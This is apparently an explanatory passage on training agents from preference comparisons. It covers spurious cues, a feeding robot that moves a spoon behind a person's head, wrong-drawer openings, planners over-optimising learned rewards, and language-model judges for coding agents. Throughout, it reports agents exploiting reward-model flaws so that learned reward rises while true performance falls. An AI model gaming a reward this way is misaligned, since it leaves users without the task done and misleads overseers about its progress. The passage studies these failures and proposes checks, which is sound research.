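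A setback counts as a preference for the earlier moment. The program skips any two moments with both kinds of mark between them. The agent's reward for each step is the change in score:

reward = *U*(*t* + 1) − *U*(*t*)

Suppose a person asks an agent to put a tissue roll in the bath. The score rises from 0 to 0.8 when the agent picks up the roll, falls to 0.1 when the agent drops it, returns to 0.8, and reaches 1.7 when the roll is in the bath. Each reward is the change in score, so the rewards are +0.8, −0.7, +0.7 and +0.9, which add up to the final score of 1.7. The agent gains no extra reward by dropping the roll and picking it up again, provided the score returns to the same value each time.

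The researchers first trained an agent to imitate people, then trained it further on the learned reward. In live sessions, the people giving the instructions judged 89% of its attempts successful, about 92% to 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. On a task that required putting one object next to another, with the result checked by a program, the agent succeeded about twice as often as one trained only by imitation. These results show that the marks contained useful information, but the study didn't train an agent on ordinary comparisons, so it doesn't show whether marks work better.

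Abramson and colleagues also tested fresh feedback on one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, annotated them and trained a new agent on the resulting reward. They then collected 66,000 sessions with the new agent and repeated the process. Each round produced a better agent, and the second scored above human players. But the second reward model had more than twice as much data, so the gain may not have come entirely from training on the newer behaviour.

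The method depends on raters recognising intermediate progress. If an agent has to take down a crooked tower before building a better one, raters may mark the first step as a setback, and the agent may learn to leave the crooked tower standing. Every mark also counts equally, whether the agent made a brief mistake or ruined the task.

### Learning a cue that happens to fit

Even when every comparison is correct, a reward model can learn to reward an irrelevant feature that always accompanies the better behaviour. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training pairs, the larger cube was always red. The reward model ordered 98% of new pairs correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54% when the researchers swapped the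 colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model usually gave a higher reward for picking up the small red cube.

The researchers then attached a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and made the model explain the choice using only features connected with that reason. In models that also learned a second task, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 82%, or 71% when the models worked from images. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of the pairs still gave 78%. A program wrote both the choices and the reasons, and people's reasons would be less tidy. If the designer already suspects that colour is a problem, varying it in the training pairs is simpler than adding reasons.

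Most cues are harder to anticipate. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 computed comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The models were very accurate on held-out pairs, but the robots trained with these models often failed.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
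|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the robot approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon toward the back of the person's head therefore predicted success almost as well as moving it closer to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. This received a higher learned reward than successful feeding, so better training on the same reward would not have helped.

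A cue can also increase some failures even as the agent's success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a general-purpose reward model built from comparisons of robot trajectories. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on a signal that the correct drawer had opened raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

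The reward model had passed the usual test, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time. Most failures were easy to score correctly because the robot had achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for an agent that maximises reward while staying close to its original policy:

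new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of exp(reward / *β*)

A smaller *β* lets the policy change more. When *β* is large, an outcome becomes more common if the average reward of its runs is above the average for all runs. Before training, the robot succeeded in 17% of runs, with an average reward of 0.64. It opened the wrong drawer in 14%, with an average of 0.61, and the remaining runs must have averaged about 0.18. If every run had its group's average reward and *β* were 0.5, successes would rise to 30% and wrong drawers to 23%. The actual figures after training were 27% and 25%. Opening the wrong drawer could become more common without scoring higher than success because it mostly replaced runs that scored far lower.

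This suggests a test before training, in which someone runs the initial policy, labels each kind of failure, and checks whether any kind scores above the runs it could replace. On a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training in that arrangement raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%, while the share fell to zero in the other two. The drawer result also carried over to a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training and 24% after. The test takes a few hundred runs, while training once takes 5,040, but it covers only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label.

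Anyone watching the videos could have seen that the robot opened the wrong drawer. This failure would therefore show up in new human comparisons, unlike the failures that raters can't see or judge.

### Searching too hard for a high score

*Over-optimisation* happens when optimising harder for a learned reward makes the true result worse. Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured it in robots that plan with a reward model, in *Goodhart in the Planner*.

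1. Start from the plan that an imitation policy would follow for the next 20 steps, and make 256 slightly different versions.
2. Simulate each version and add up the rewards that the model predicts.
3. Average the plans, giving each a weight of exp(predicted reward / *λ*).
4. Carry out the first action of the averaged plan and start again.

A small *λ* gives the highest-scoring plans almost all the weight, so the search optimises harder. The search creates the same pressure towards high scores as ordinary training and makes that pressure easy to adjust, but only the planner's weights change and the policy doesn't learn anything. The program used the true simulator, so failures couldn't come from wrong predictions of the robot's movements.

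One author compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true scores. Excluding ties, 97.6% of the choices matched the true ranking, and the reward model was 97% accurate on held-out pairs. Using the learned reward, gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, with a true return of 851. Hard search never opened it, and the true return fell to 216. The imitation policy alone scored 898 and always opened the drawer. Hard search with the true reward scored 1,090, so the search did not cause the failure.

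The most likely cause is the 55 pairs that the author couldn't tell apart. With all 300 pairs labelled in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Leaving out 55 random pairs gave the same result, but hard search never opened the drawer when the 55 close pairs were left out. A planner has to choose between slightly different versions of one plan, and people find those comparisons hardest. This fits Metcalf and colleagues' explanation for the late gap in their study, although the labels here came from a single person.

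Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a given error can cost. Let *σ* be the spread of the model's errors across the *N* plans. If the planner divides its weight equally among the best *k*, then

true gain ≥ predicted gain − *σ* × √(*N*/*k* − 1)

Suppose the predicted rewards follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and the errors have a spread of 0.5. Averaging the best 64 of 256 plans has a predicted gain of about 1.27 and a guaranteed gain of 1.27 − 0.5 × √3 = 0.40. Choosing the single best plan has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but a guaranteed gain of 2.8 − 0.5 × √255, or about −5. This is the worst case, in which the errors inflate the predicted rewards of exactly the plans that the planner picks, and hard search selects for such plans.

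High accuracy on held-out pairs did not ensure accurate scores for the planner's plans. One reward model for the drawer task, fitted to 500 computed comparisons, predicted about 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. However, search helped on a window-opening task at every number of labels, and it did no harm on the drawer task with 2,000 computed comparisons.

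Comparing the planner's own behaviour helped most. When half of the 500 computed comparisons used clips from the planner's runs, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. The researchers also used 100 comparisons of possible plans to decide how hard to search. The drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs when the author who had labelled the training pairs made these comparisons, and in all 10 when the other author made them. A person who shares the reward model's mistakes may not notice them. But both authors had called about 70% of these pairs ties, and correcting for the ties also raised the first author's result to 10 of 10.

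### Letting a language model compare the runs

Collecting new comparisons throughout training is expensive, so some researchers use a language model as the judge. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents that fix software bugs. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and automatic tests mark each one as a pass or a fail. If all eight fail, they get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them, even if one came close.

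Wu and colleagues had the model under training compare pairs of its own failed attempts at the same task. Given a summary of each attempt and a correct solution, the model judged which attempt had made more useful progress and rated the strength of its preference. Wu and colleagues used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these judgments into scores, then converted the scores into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. A passing attempt earned a reward of 1, so a failed attempt could never earn more than a passing one.

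A model with 14 billion parameters solved 34.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, up from 32.1%. In a shorter run, the share rose from 31.0% to 33.2%, while random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%. The gains are small, but they also appeared with a larger model and on two other benchmarks. The extra judging added about 20% to the training time.

These results show that the judgements helped the agent pass tests, but not that a software developer would have made the same choices. Wu and colleagues checked the judge only against another language model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by macro F1, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and declined later in training. Coin tosses would score about 0.5. Some of the agreement could also come from mistakes the two models share.

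People still need to check the judge on a sample of pairs, with the same correct solution in front of them. If developers and the judge agree on 140 of 200 pairs, agreement is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 63% to 76%. Whether that is good enough depends on how often two developers agree with each other. If they agree on 72% of pairs, the judge agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. Agreement of 90% between developers would mean that the judge fails to account for something the developers notice.

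Researchers should draw the sample from the current agent and repeat the check during training. In this method the judge changes along with the agent, so the two probably have the same blind spots. Developers should also compare some passing attempts, since a program can pass its tests and still be impossible to maintain.

### A working sequence

These experiments suggest a sequence for training on comparisons, although none of them tested all of it.

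1. **Hold out pairs before training.** Set aside whole runs and starting states, because clips from the same run resemble each other too closely for a fair test. Include pairs that break likely cues, such as a small red cube beside a large blue one, and check how the reward model scores the initial policy's different kinds of failure.
2. **Collect new pairs from the current policy.** Stop at regular intervals and have people compare its latest behaviour, including the clips with the highest predicted reward. Test the reward model on these pairs before training it on them. If it is right about 95% of the old pairs and 65% of the new ones, the agent has moved beyond what the model learned.
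3. **Have fresh raters compare policies.** Show them whole runs of the current policy and an earlier one, from the same starting states and in random order. They should be people whose choices did not train the reward model, and they should see a second camera angle or a fuller log if possible. Use a program to check task success wherever one can.
4. **Stop when the reward rises but the fresh raters' preference does not.** Go back to the last policy they clearly preferred, and collect more comparisons before continuing.

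The last step needs a threshold chosen in advance. Suppose the learned reward has risen by 20%, but raters prefer the new policy in only 104 of 200 independent comparisons. That 52% preference rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 59%, so it isn't good evidence of improvement. The policy may have reached its limit, or the raters may be unable to see a real gain. Measuring task success can help distinguish these cases, but the comparisons don't justify further training on the same reward model in either case.

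A fall in the raters' preference is a reason to stop even if the learned reward isn't rising. In Bakshi and Bose's experiment with human labels, the reward model's estimate of the robot's runs fell as the search got harder, so a designer waiting for the learned reward to rise would have missed the failure.

Raters should also compare each new policy with a fixed early one. If every version wins 48% of comparisons with the version before it, 200 comparisons between consecutive versions will rarely reveal the decline. Under the Bradley-Terry model, after five such steps the latest version would win only 40% of comparisons with the first.
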